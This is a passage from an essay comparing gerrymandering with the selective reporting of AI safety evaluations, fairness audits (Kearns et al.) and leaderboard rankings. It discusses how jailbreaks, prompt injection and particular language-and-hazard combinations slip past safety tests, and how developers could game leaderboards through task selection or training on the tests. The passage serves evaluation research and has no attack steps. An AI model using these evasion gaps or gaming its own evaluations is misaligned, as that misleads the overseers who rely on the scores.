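Suppose Red has 52% of the vote in a state with ten districts of equal turnout, and any district Red gives up is 25% Red. If Red aims to win *k* districts, its share in each is (10 × 52 − (10 − *k*) × 25)/*k* percent.

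| Districts Red aims to win | Red's share in each | Loss of vote share that would bring Red down to a tie in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70.0% | 20.0 points |
| 7 | 63.6% | 13.6 points |
| 8 | 58.8% | 8.8 points |
| 9 | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 52.0% | 2.0 points |

Suppose Red loses the same number of points in every district, which political scientists call a uniform swing. If Red loses 4 points, the nine-district map still gives it nine seats, three more than the cautious six-district map. But if it loses 6 points, the nine-district map gives it none, while the cautious map still gives it six. The textbook gerrymander described earlier has no margin, so any swing against Red would undo it.

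The Republican maps of 2025 and 2026 did include safety margins. The Associated Press's *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026) estimates that Trump would have won more than 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the redrawn target districts. Justin Levitt, a law professor at Loyola, told the AP that such a district is "relatively safe" in normal times. But a party with 54% in a two-way race loses the district if its share falls by more than 4 points.

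National polls pointed to a swing of about that size. Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points in 2024. In late October 2026, Democrats led the average of House polls by 8.3 points, according to Stanton's *Republicans on Defense in Districts GOP Redrew to Win Midterm*. The gap between the parties had shifted by nearly 10 points, or about 5 points in each party's share.

Map-makers had also moved Republican voters out of some existing Republican districts to create the new ones. *What Hath Redistricting Wrought?* reports that Kyle Kondik of the University of Virginia counted 187 districts where Trump had received at least 55% of the vote, the same number as before the redrawing. As a group, however, these districts had become slightly less Republican. Roher (2026) writes in *Democrats hold ground in redrawn U.S. House seats, but GOP avoids washout* that Republicans only narrowly won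 several Florida seats that had looked safe. The Florida map gained Republicans no seats, and a somewhat larger swing against them could have lost them several.

### Did the maps backfire?

A party that loses seats in a bad year might have lost even more under the old map, so the loss alone doesn't show that the new map backfired. A better test is to count the same votes under both maps, much as ensemble analysis counts them under thousands.

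Commentators disagreed about the result, largely because they used different baselines. Aaron Blake of CNN, quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026), wrote that the redrawing had cost Republicans seats overall, mainly because the North Carolina map spread their voters too thin. But Rakich estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, with gains in Texas and Florida, and called North Carolina "maybe a dummymander". The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), also concluded that only North Carolina's map had backfired, and barely. The Times added that Democrats might have come close to winning two-thirds of the House if every state had used party-blind maps.

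The comparisons with the old maps are more convincing because they separate the effect of the new lines from the swing in votes. Republicans missed most of their targets but still probably won more seats than they would have under the old maps. In June, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that the new lines had raised the amount by which Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins to win the House from 3.1 points to 4.9. The swing to Democrats was large enough to overcome that disadvantage.

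Wagner (2026), in *How North Carolina Democrats flipped several House seats in historically GOP districts*, reports that the seats Democrats gained in North Carolina were in districts that Republicans had redrawn in 2023. Some of the thinning there therefore probably predates Trump's campaign for new maps.

Recounting votes under the old lines has a weakness too, since it assumes the same candidates would have run and everyone would have voted the same way. The Texas district that Republican Monica De La Cruz lost shows how much else can matter. It had the same share of Trump-leaning voters as her old district, so a thinner margin can't explain the loss. But about three in five of its voting-age residents were new to her, and her opponent, Bobby Pulido, was a well-known singer with a Latin Grammy. Hispanic voters had also moved away from Republicans nationally. About a third said they voted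 Republican for the House, while roughly four in ten had voted for Trump in 2024.

### A test suite fitted to past results

The Texas map-makers relied heavily on how people had voted in 2024. The Rio Grande Valley had moved toward Trump that year, and the new lines would work best if its Latino voters kept supporting Republicans. The man who drew the map said he wanted seats that were "winnable under the right circumstances" (Birenbaum, 2026, *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short*).

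An evaluator who chooses tests after seeing the results takes a similar risk. In the earlier example, a model passed 24 of 40 tests, and the published suite contained 8 of those 24. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some of those passes were luck. If the model had a 60% chance of passing each test, it would pass an average of 4.8 of the 8 on a second run. If its answers never varied, it would pass all 8 again. Most models presumably fall between these extremes, so a second run is a simple way to check whether the evaluator chose tests that the model had passed by luck.

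New attacks can have the same effect as a swing. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, where the model passed nine of ten categories despite 19 unsafe answers, it scored exactly 90% in each of the nine. It would fail all nine if a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to bypass a model's safeguards, produced one more unsafe answer in each. In the version with two failed categories and eight clean ones, the jailbreak would have to produce two unsafe answers in each of the eight, or 16 in all, for the model to fail them. Reporting the score for each category, rather than only the number passed, would show this difference.

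Test selection doesn't always involve this trade-off, however. A party can't strengthen one district without taking supporters from another, but an evaluator can drop the tests a model fails and keep only those it passes comfortably. The resulting suite may be both flattering and very stable, since rerunning it, even with new attacks on the same topics, could give the same high score when the model's weaknesses lie in what the evaluator left out. An evaluator who selects tests this way therefore has much less reason for restraint than a greedy map-maker, who risks creating a dummymander.

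### Deployment has no election day

When voters turned against the Republican maps, everyone could see it within days. An election has a fixed date, and officials count every valid vote in the same districts that the map-makers drew. A party that misjudges its maps loses seats. Detailed results are public, so journalists could also recalculate the result under the old maps.

Nothing comparable happens after a company releases a model. People use it at different times and for different purposes, mostly in private. Someone who wanted help with fraud and got it has no reason to report the answer. Others may not realize an answer was dangerous. The developer can monitor some of this use, but if the monitoring misses the same kinds of harm as the original tests, both will look accurate.

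Even a complete list of known failures wouldn't show whether the suite's score was accurate, because calculating a failure rate also requires the number of requests of each kind. Suppose a suite has 100 prompts on fraud and the model answers 95 safely. A thousand reports of fraudulent use after release would be compatible with that score or with a much worse one, depending on how many requests for help with fraud the model had received. Outsiders rarely have that number, so people can keep citing the published score after the model's behavior or its users have changed, and people may be harmed before the developer faces any consequences.

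Evaluators could imitate part of an election by committing to retest the model on a set date after release, using new prompts and current attacks, and to publish the results in the original categories. This would reveal some of the drift since the first test. But somebody would still choose the sample, and the retest wouldn't measure what had happened to actual users.

### Retaliation between states

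The 2025 maps set off a redistricting race on a scale not seen since the 1960s, according to Michigan Public. The race may continue. Lawmakers in Mississippi and New York were already taking steps toward new maps before the November election. Missouri voters rejected their legislature's map, and Maryland voters approved a measure that could allow a new map there. John Bisognano, who leads the Democratic Party's redistricting committee, argues in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme* (2026) that Democratic states are now better able to respond with their own maps.

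None of this is evidence of a similar race among AI developers, whose incentives differ. The House has a fixed number of seats, so five extra Democratic seats in California offset five extra Republican ones in Texas, whereas one developer's high safety score doesn't lower another's. Retaliation also depends on seeing what the other side has done. Texas passed its map as a public law, but a developer may never learn which tests a rival ran but didn't report.

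A weaker version of the race is plausible where customers compare models by score. If one company reports only its best categories, a competitor that reports everything may look less safe and could be tempted to report selectively too. To show this happens, researchers would need dated records of what each developer tested and published, and signs that one changed its selection because another had.

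## Fairness gerrymandering: classifiers that look fair on the groups chosen for the test

A developer can report the score for every category and still hide a serious failure if the model fails only on certain combinations of categories. Each category's average then mixes the failures with good results on other cases in that category. Researchers on algorithmic fairness call this fairness gerrymandering, a term that Kearns, Neel and colleagues introduced in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018).

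Their paper is about classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan. People usually test a classifier for fairness by picking a few groups, often by race or gender, and comparing a statistic such as the acceptance rate across them. Fairness gerrymandering occurs when a classifier looks fair on each of those groups but treats some combination of them very differently. The term covers both accidental and deliberate cases.

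### Black men and white women

Suppose half of a population is Black and half white, half of each race are men, and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Its acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so a test of either attribute alone shows no disparity. But it accepts everyone in two of the four combinations of race and gender and no one in the other two. If half the people in every combination were qualified, a test limited to qualified applicants would also miss this, because the acceptance rate for each race and each gender would still be one half.

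Kearns and colleagues therefore propose a standard that applies to a large collection of subgroups. For a subgroup *g*, let α(*g*) be its share of the population and β(*g*) the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier is fair if α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ for every subgroup in the collection, where γ is a small number chosen in advance. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for women as a whole but 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for Black women, so the classifier fails for any γ below 0.125.

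Multiplying by the group's share makes the standard lenient toward small groups. Kearns and colleagues need some leniency because nobody can estimate an acceptance rate reliably from a handful of people. But if γ is 0.01, a classifier could reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and still count as fair.

A second version of the standard compares false positive rates, meaning how often the classifier outputs yes when the right answer is no. In this version, the group's share counts only members for whom the right answer is no.

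### Why an audit can miss a mistreated group

The number of subgroups grows very quickly with the number of attributes. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3<sup>18</sup> possible groups, or about 387 million. The main difficulty is searching through these groups rather than collecting enough data, since the sample needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

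Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially a learning problem. The classifier in the example accepts half of all applicants, and a coin toss would predict its decisions correctly half the time. Predicting rejection for Black women and acceptance for everyone else is right 75% of the time. In general, if a classifier accepts half of all applicants and some group has an unfairness of γ, a rule based on that group can predict the decisions with an accuracy of at least ½ + γ. Conversely, a rule with that accuracy identifies a group with an unfairness of at least γ/2.

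An auditor who looks for a mistreated group is therefore looking for a simple rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning. It is "weak" because the rule only has to beat chance by some margin, and "agnostic" because nobody assumes that a perfect rule exists. Under standard assumptions about computation, no fast auditing method is guaranteed to find a mistreated group in every dataset that contains one, even when the rules are just conditions joined by "and".

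The result is less discouraging in practice. Common methods such as logistic regression often learn useful rules even without a theoretical guarantee, and an auditor can use them to search for mistreated groups. If the search finds one, anyone can confirm it by calculating that group's rate. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the classifier is fair, because it may have missed a mistreated group.

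### The Learner and the Auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use this kind of search to train fairer classifiers, through a game between two algorithms. The Learner looks for a classifier with few errors. The Auditor looks for the subgroup that exceeds the bound γ by the most and penalizes the Learner for it. The Learner then looks for a classifier that keeps the sum of errors and penalties low, and the Auditor searches again. In the example, the Auditor might first penalize the treatment of Black women. If the Learner responded by accepting more of them, the Auditor would next penalize the treatment of whichever group was now worst off.

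Over many rounds, the players approach a balance in which neither can do much better by changing its strategy. The result is a mixture of the Learner's classifiers, with one picked at random for each decision. A fair solution always exists, because a classifier that accepts everyone treats all groups alike, though such a classifier may be useless, much like a language model that refuses every request.

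The researchers tried the method on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities with 122 features drawn from the census, police surveys and FBI crime figures. They treated 18 features as protected, most of them about race, such as the racial makeup of the population and of the police force. The classifier had to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive was a community wrongly labeled as high-crime. The Auditor could define a group by taking a weighted sum of the protected features and setting a cut-off.

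Most runs had roughly settled after about 8,000 rounds. The best classifiers ranged from an error rate of about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% with no unfairness. By comparison, always predicting low crime would have been wrong about 30% of the time. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean, for example, that low-crime communities in some group made up 10% of the dataset and had a false positive rate 25 percentage points from the average. Removing that unfairness would add roughly 180 mistakes among the 1,994 communities.

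The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how well the classifiers would do on other data, because the researchers measured the results on the same data they used for training. "No unfairness" means only that the Auditor found none, and its regression method could have missed a group that was treated unfairly.

### The group of everyone the classifier got wrong

No imperfect classifier can be fair to every conceivable group, because a critic who knows its mistakes can always define a group of exactly the people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its data instead of real ones.

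They respond by limiting which groups count. Each group must be defined by a reasonably simple rule that uses the protected attributes, and the permitted rules together must have a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people for which the rules can pick out every possible subset. It is 19 for the weighted rules in the crime experiment, so the Auditor could not single out an arbitrary list of misclassified communities among the 1,994. The bound also means that, with a large enough sample, the unfairness measured for every permitted group is likely to be close to its true value in the population.

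This is a good answer to the objection, but somebody still has to choose the attributes. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that other features in the crime data, such as those about gender, arguably deserve protection too. A classifier could be fair to every group defined by the 18 chosen features and still be unfair to a group defined by race and gender together. Chief Justice Roberts raised a similar objection in *Rucho*, that the neutral baseline depended on whose criteria were used.

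Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, extend the concept from decisions to the explanations that accompany them. For instance, two similar loan applicants may both be accepted, but debt may weigh more heavily against one of them in the explanation because of the group they belong to.

### English chemistry and Hindi fraud

The same pattern can appear in a safety evaluation. Suppose a model refuses all harmful English prompts about chemistry and all harmful Hindi prompts about fraud, but answers all harmful Hindi prompts about chemistry and all harmful English prompts about fraud. If there are equally many prompts of each kind, the refusal rates are:

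| | Chemistry | Fraud | Both hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Hindi | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both languages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A table by language shows 50% for both languages, and a table by hazard shows 50% for both hazards. Neither reveals that the model helps everyone who asks about chemical weapons in Hindi. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the model failed on role-play and Tamil whatever the subject, so an evaluator could have exposed the problem by reporting results by style as well as by subject, but here separate tables for language and hazard aren't enough.

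A refusal rate of 50% would fail any sensible pass mark, but the same thing can happen at higher scores. Suppose a suite covers ten languages and ten hazards, with ten harmful prompts for each of the 100 combinations. In each language, the model refuses every prompt except those for one hazard, and that hazard is different for each language. Every language and every hazard scores 90%, so with a pass mark of 90% the model passes all twenty categories, even though there are ten combinations in which it never refuses. A pass mark of 95% would catch this, but the same pattern across 50 languages and 50 hazards would produce averages of 98%.

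The formula from Kearns and colleagues is a poor fit here because it multiplies each group's gap from the average by the group's size. Each failed combination contains 1% of the prompts and scores 90 points below the average, so its unfairness is only 0.009. A bound of 0.01 would allow that failure even if the combination concerned chemical weapons. The evaluator also decides what share of the prompts each combination gets, whereas a group's share of the population is not the evaluator's choice. It would be better to include a minimum number of prompts for every combination and report the worst results.

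Looking for the worst results can also turn up combinations that look bad only by chance. Adding ten styles of attack would give 1,000 combinations, or 10,000 prompts at ten per combination. Even if the model had the same 5% chance of an unsafe answer on every prompt, about a dozen combinations would show three or more unsafe answers out of ten. This is a milder version of the problem with the misclassified group, since a search through enough combinations will always find some that look bad. Evaluators can check by writing new prompts for the suspicious combinations, because a real weakness should show up again and most chance results should not.

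### Evidence from language models

Evaluators don't usually publish results in enough detail to reveal such patterns. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), most published safety evaluations give one score per system, sometimes with a table for the largest languages.

In a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government-backed bodies, differences between French and English results largely cancelled out. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages and five categories of harm. On average, French and English results differed by only about 1%. But both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of questions about private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on prompt injection,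 in which hidden or conflicting instructions are meant to make a model misbehave.

The prompt-injection result is more reliable than the private-information result because it rests on 251 prompts. The private-information set had only 36, so a gap of 6 to 8 points is two or three answers. One of the models showed a similar split in Japanese. Prompt injection succeeded against it 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, but it did slightly better in Japanese on a small set of other sensitive questions.

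Who organizes the work also affects which combinations get tested. Singapore's institute led the exercise. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models or define the measures, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

A good average can also hide a single bad combination. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) tested models in five languages and 32 hazard categories. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave safe answers to 95% of the Italian prompts overall but only 68% of those about tax crime. In German, Spanish and French, it scored between 93% and 99% on tax crime. Reporting only averages by language would have hidden the problem, and reporting only averages by hazard would have made it look much milder.

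Inconsistency across languages seems to be common, but the most striking figure makes it look worse than it is. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. All 12 versions of a prompt received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. The test is demanding because a single different label counts as disagreement, even if the change is from a safe answer to a refusal. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The result is good evidence that behavior varies with language, but it doesn't mean that nearly nine in ten prompts become dangerous in translation.

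Sometimes a table of results by language is enough to reveal the problem. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, so an English-only test would have given it a perfect score. When given the same prompts in five other languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9%).

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translating a harmful request is rarely enough on its own to jailbreak newer models. The combination of language and phrasing still matters. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus with 60 harmful requests in English and Hausa, phrased in four ways. Switching to Hausa made some models less safe and others safer, and the size of the effect depended on the phrasing. Across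 the combinations, the share of safe answers ranged from 8% to 77%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise found that the ranking of three Claude models varied with the type of harm, and that pooled figures mixed the effects of different attacks.

A good score in one combination may also have little to do with safety. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their answers were too poorly written to be useful, not because they refused. Such a model could become more dangerous as its language skills improved. Evaluators should count incoherent answers separately from refusals, especially when comparing languages.

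These studies show that safety varies across combinations, often by a lot. None of them found failures that cancel out as neatly as those in the Hindi and English example, and tables by language or hazard alone would have revealed some of the weaknesses. The reason to check combinations is to catch the failures those tables would miss, such as the Italian answers about tax crime.

### Where the political comparison is loose

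In an election, district lines cause harm because moving them can change who governs. In the loan example, the classifier rejects Black women however anyone groups the results, and the choice of groups only conceals this. Safety evaluations fall somewhere between the two. The categories don't change the model's answers, but they can conceal a failure, which can affect what reaches the public if a company uses the scores to decide whether to release the model.

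The categories also overlap, unlike districts. A voter belongs to one district, but a Black woman belongs to both a racial group and a gender group, and a prompt has both a language and a hazard. Failures can therefore be spread thinly across several sets of categories at once, which resembles cracking except that no rival party benefits.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that map-makers adjust the lines to suit the voters, whereas in fairness gerrymandering the groups are often fixed in advance by law or custom, and the classifier's decisions happen to fit them. Training could make this more likely. If a developer trains a model until its average is good enough for every reported language and hazard, nothing in that target discourages failures on particular combinations of the two. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model to meet targets for the averages and another to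 meet targets for the combinations, then compare their worst results on new prompts.

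## SuperGLUE and other leaderboards: how far the choice of tasks changes the winner

Most of the examples so far concern a single model that passes or fails. A leaderboard ranks many models on the same tasks. Two evaluators who average different tasks can name different winners, even if every score they report is accurate. The best evidence comes from tests of ability rather than safety, because those tests have full tables of scores for dozens or even thousands of models.

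### Six winners from eight tasks

In 2021, SuperGLUE was one of the main tests of how well language models understood text. A model's overall score is an average of its scores on eight tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked 55 models using different selections of those tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks gave six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. The top five varied about as much.

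The results for ten of the designs show how easily a choice of tasks could have promoted one of them. The Switch Transformer came first on all eight tasks combined. The Universal Transformer came first on a test of what pronouns refer to, a mixture-of-experts model on a test of word meanings, and a design called Adaptive Softmax on a pair of tasks about answering questions and drawing inferences. But three of the ten never reached the top five in any selection that Dehghani and colleagues list, so the choice of tasks could change which strong model won but couldn't make a weak one win. Many of the 55 models were variations on one basic design, so the leaders' scores were probably close.

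Other benchmarks gave similar results. When 32 models were compared on 19 image tasks, 12 different models came first on at least one. On the Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, BigBird had the best average over five tasks. Removing the task about nested lists put the Sparse Transformer first, and removing the task about tracing paths put the ordinary Transformer first.

The choice of tasks can favor some models even when the evaluator is honest. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits models that can process them together. Because nearly all researchers used GLUE, these models had an advantage that nobody had deliberately given them. This closely resembles unintentional gerrymandering, except that the advantage came from the research community's habits rather than from geography.

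Rankings of models newer than those of 2021 still depend on the tasks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports substantial variation across the subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects from formal logic to world history. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. Most studies in that field report results on about four datasets. By choosing which four to report, a researcher could have presented any of six methods as the best and any of ten as among the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

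Small suites can still work well if people choose the tasks neutrally. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains why a subset of tasks can preserve the full ranking of AI agents, even when it changes their scores. Tasks that about half the agents pass do the most to separate strong agents from weak ones, and leaving out tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail loses little information about the order.

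### Choosing datasets after seeing the scores

The danger is greater when someone sees all the results before deciding which to publish. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method. The archive contains datasets of measurements over time, such as heartbeats, and the usual baseline classifies each series by finding the most similar one. The silly method did the same after discarding the first quarter of every series. In a mock report on 20 datasets selected after seeing the results, it beat the baseline on all 20.

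It reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the 85 datasets in the full archive. The mock report gave true numbers for those 19 and one narrower win, but left out the failures, including a set of medical images on which accuracy fell by 23 points.

For several years, researchers who wanted the archive had to promise informally to test on all of it, but some reported results on only a subset. Dau and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone picked a subset before or after seeing the results. There can also be good reasons to use one. One team explained that it chose 17 small datasets because its method was slow.

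Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, worked out how often such a reporter could succeed by luck alone. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, so that any difference between them on a dataset is random noise. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance would produce one at least as good with a probability of no more than α, often 5%. A single dataset therefore has a probability of 1 − α of not giving a significant result, and *N* independent datasets all fail to give one with a probability of (1 − α)<sup>*N*</sup>. A reporter who tests all *N* and publishes the best has a significant result to show with a probability of

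1 − (1 − α)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For α = 0.05 and *N* = 20, this is 64%. With 66 datasets, it is 97%.

Requiring results on many datasets doesn't help if the reporter still chooses the datasets. Komiyama and Maehara prove that a reporter who publishes results on nearly half of all the datasets can still make a useless method look significant, and that this becomes easier as the number of datasets grows. Significance depends on the average result. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of *n* results needs to be only about 1.645/√*n* to count as significant at the 5% level, so the threshold falls as *n* rises. But the better half of the noise averages about 0.8 however many datasets there are. A reporter who publishes the best 20 results out of 40 needs an average of 0.37 and will usually have about twice that.

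The theorem covers selections of less than half the datasets, but larger selections can also be misleading. With 100 datasets, dropping only the ten worst results raises the expected average of the other 90 to about 0.19. The significance threshold for 90 results is 0.17, so a method with no advantage would look significant more often than not.

A stricter test compares the published average with what the best *n* of *N* results would average by chance. But readers need to know *N* to use it, and often only the reporter does. The test also sets the same threshold for honest reporters as for those who cherry-pick. Someone who chose ten of 30 results to publish without looking at them first would need an average well above 1, compared with about 0.5 under the usual test, so the stricter test would miss many real improvements.

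Komiyama and Maehara then tried selecting favorable datasets from real data. On 66 datasets, each requiring cases to be sorted into two classes, they compared logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Boosted trees were better on average, by 0.13 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the more common class and 1 means perfect accuracy. But on the five datasets that most favored logistic regression, it appeared to beat boosted trees with a p-value of about 0.0026, a result that chance alone would produce roughly once in 400 attempts. An inspector who drew five datasets at random could usually detect this selection.

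A milder form of the problem arises even if nobody selects anything. Ranking models by score tends to put the lucky ones at the top, so the winner's score is probably an overestimate. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that the usual margin of error for a single model doesn't account for this effect. It recommends estimating how often each model would finish in each place if evaluators drew a new set of tasks from the same source.

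### Tasks as voters

A leaderboard has the same mathematical structure as an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. Each task ranks the models by score, and the aggregation rule combines these rankings or scores into a result. Dropping a task is like removing a voter who may make up an eighth of the electorate.

The common aggregation rules all have counterparts in voting:

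- **Arithmetic mean.** Each task gives every model a score, and the highest average wins. In elections, this is range voting.
- **Mean win rate.** For each task, evaluators calculate the share of rival models that a model beats, then average these shares. If there are no ties, the order is the same as under the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.
- **Pairwise majority.** One model beats another if it does better on more tasks. A model that beats every other in this way is a Condorcet winner.
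- **Number of tests passed.** This corresponds to approval voting, where voters can approve as many candidates as they like and the one with the most approvals wins.

The well-known defects of voting rules also appear in benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy, speed and brevity as three voters. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote gave no winner. Cycles like this appeared in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

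Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On the world history questions, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. Llama-2 was less accurate than every other model there, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus, which therefore dropped one place in the speed ranking. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

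The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no reasonable rule for ranking three or more candidates can avoid every such defect for all possible sets of votes. But real benchmarks don't produce all possible sets. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues examined, the rankings on every subject followed a pattern that rules out majority cycles.

### Controlling the electorate

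In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it would be for the person running an election, called the chair, to choose the winner without changing anyone's vote. Researchers call this control. The chair knows how everyone will vote and can add voters from a reserve list, delete voters, or divide them into two groups. If the chair divides them, each group picks a nominee, and then all the voters choose between the nominees.

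*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) brings together the results for three voting rules. In the table, "easy" means a fast method always finds a way for the chair's candidate to win if there is one. "Hard" means the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

| What the chair does | Plurality (most first places) | Condorcet (beats every rival) | Approval (most approvals) |
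|---|---|---|---|
| Adds voters | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Deletes voters | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Divides voters into two groups | Easy or hard, depending on how ties work | Hard | Hard |

Dividing voters into groups can elect a candidate whom most of them rank last. Suppose that two of five voters prefer candidate A, two prefer B, and one prefers C, whom the other four rank last. The chair puts C's supporter in one group and everyone else in the other. C wins the first group. A and B tie in the second, and if the rules eliminate tied candidates, that group has no nominee and C wins the election.

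This isn't quite gerrymandering, because the whole electorate votes again at the end. *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (2014) points out that the groups can also be any size, so a chair could put three voters in one and the rest of a large state in the other. *Gerrymandering on graphs* (2021) studies a closer model, in which a candidate has to win more districts than anyone else and each district must be in one piece. That problem is also NP-complete, even with two candidates and two districts. Few leaderboards have districts or nominees, so the results on adding and deleting voters matter more for them.

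"Hard" describes the worst case as elections grow very large. Real cases are often much easier, so the label is not a safeguard. In *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014), Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann used ordinary commercial software to find the smallest set of voters or candidates to delete under several rules, including range voting. The software solved all their test elections quickly on a personal computer. Leaderboards also have very few voters. A suite of 24 tasks has fewer than 17 million possible selections, so a computer can try every one. The Borda count is also hard to control in general, but *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) lists methods that work well when there are few votes.

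A chair who only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning has an even easier job, since there are fast methods for doing this by adding or deleting voters under all three rules in the table. A developer who wanted to move a rival out of first place on a leaderboard, and didn't mind which model replaced it, would face this simpler problem.

Some leaderboards rely on human votes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models and pick the better one, and a statistical method turns these votes into a ranking. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) analyzed 57,477 of the votes. Removing five of them, or reversing three, changed which model came first.

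The small numbers are less alarming than they sound, because they mainly show that the top two models were almost level. The ranking should have presented them that way. The researchers had picked the most influential votes, and random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Across their datasets, swapping two neighboring models by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average.

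### Training on the tasks

Bribery changes the votes, whereas control changes only who can cast them. A developer can do something similar to bribery on a leaderboard by training a model on the test tasks, which raises its scores on those tasks without necessarily making it better at anything else.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would need to train on to put a given model first. The tasks in the suite stay the same, so the results concern bribery rather than the effect of choosing tasks. The scores come from two leaderboards, BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks) and MMLU (22 models). The table gives the median across all the models.

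| Aggregation rule | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed out of 24 | MMLU: subjects needed out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

A simplified example shows why mean win rate is much harder to manipulate than the arithmetic mean. Suppose a middling model scores 50% on each of 24 tasks and beats half its rivals, while the leader scores 75% on each and beats 95% of its rivals. Suppose also that training the middling model on a task raises its score there to 100%. Under the arithmetic mean, it then leads by 25 points on that task, which offsets the 25 points it trails by on another, so it can tie with the leader by training on 12 tasks. Under mean win rate, it leads by only 5 points on each trained task and trails by 45 on each of the others, so it needs to train on 22 tasks to catch up.

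The choice of rule matters less for models that start near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, a developer who trained on five tasks or fewer could put about 1% of the models first if the ranking used the arithmetic mean, 0.5% if it used mean win rate, and 0.3% if it used pairwise majority. These models matter more than the typical model behind the median figures because they have a realistic chance of leading. For them, pairwise majority resisted this manipulation at least as well as mean win rate.

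Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training produces perfect scores on the chosen tasks and does no harm elsewhere. Real training on leaked tests may help less and can make a model worse at other tasks, so developers would probably need to choose more tasks than these figures suggest.

They also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count. As with control, this hardness offers little practical protection, because they computed exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software.

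### Large wins and narrow wins

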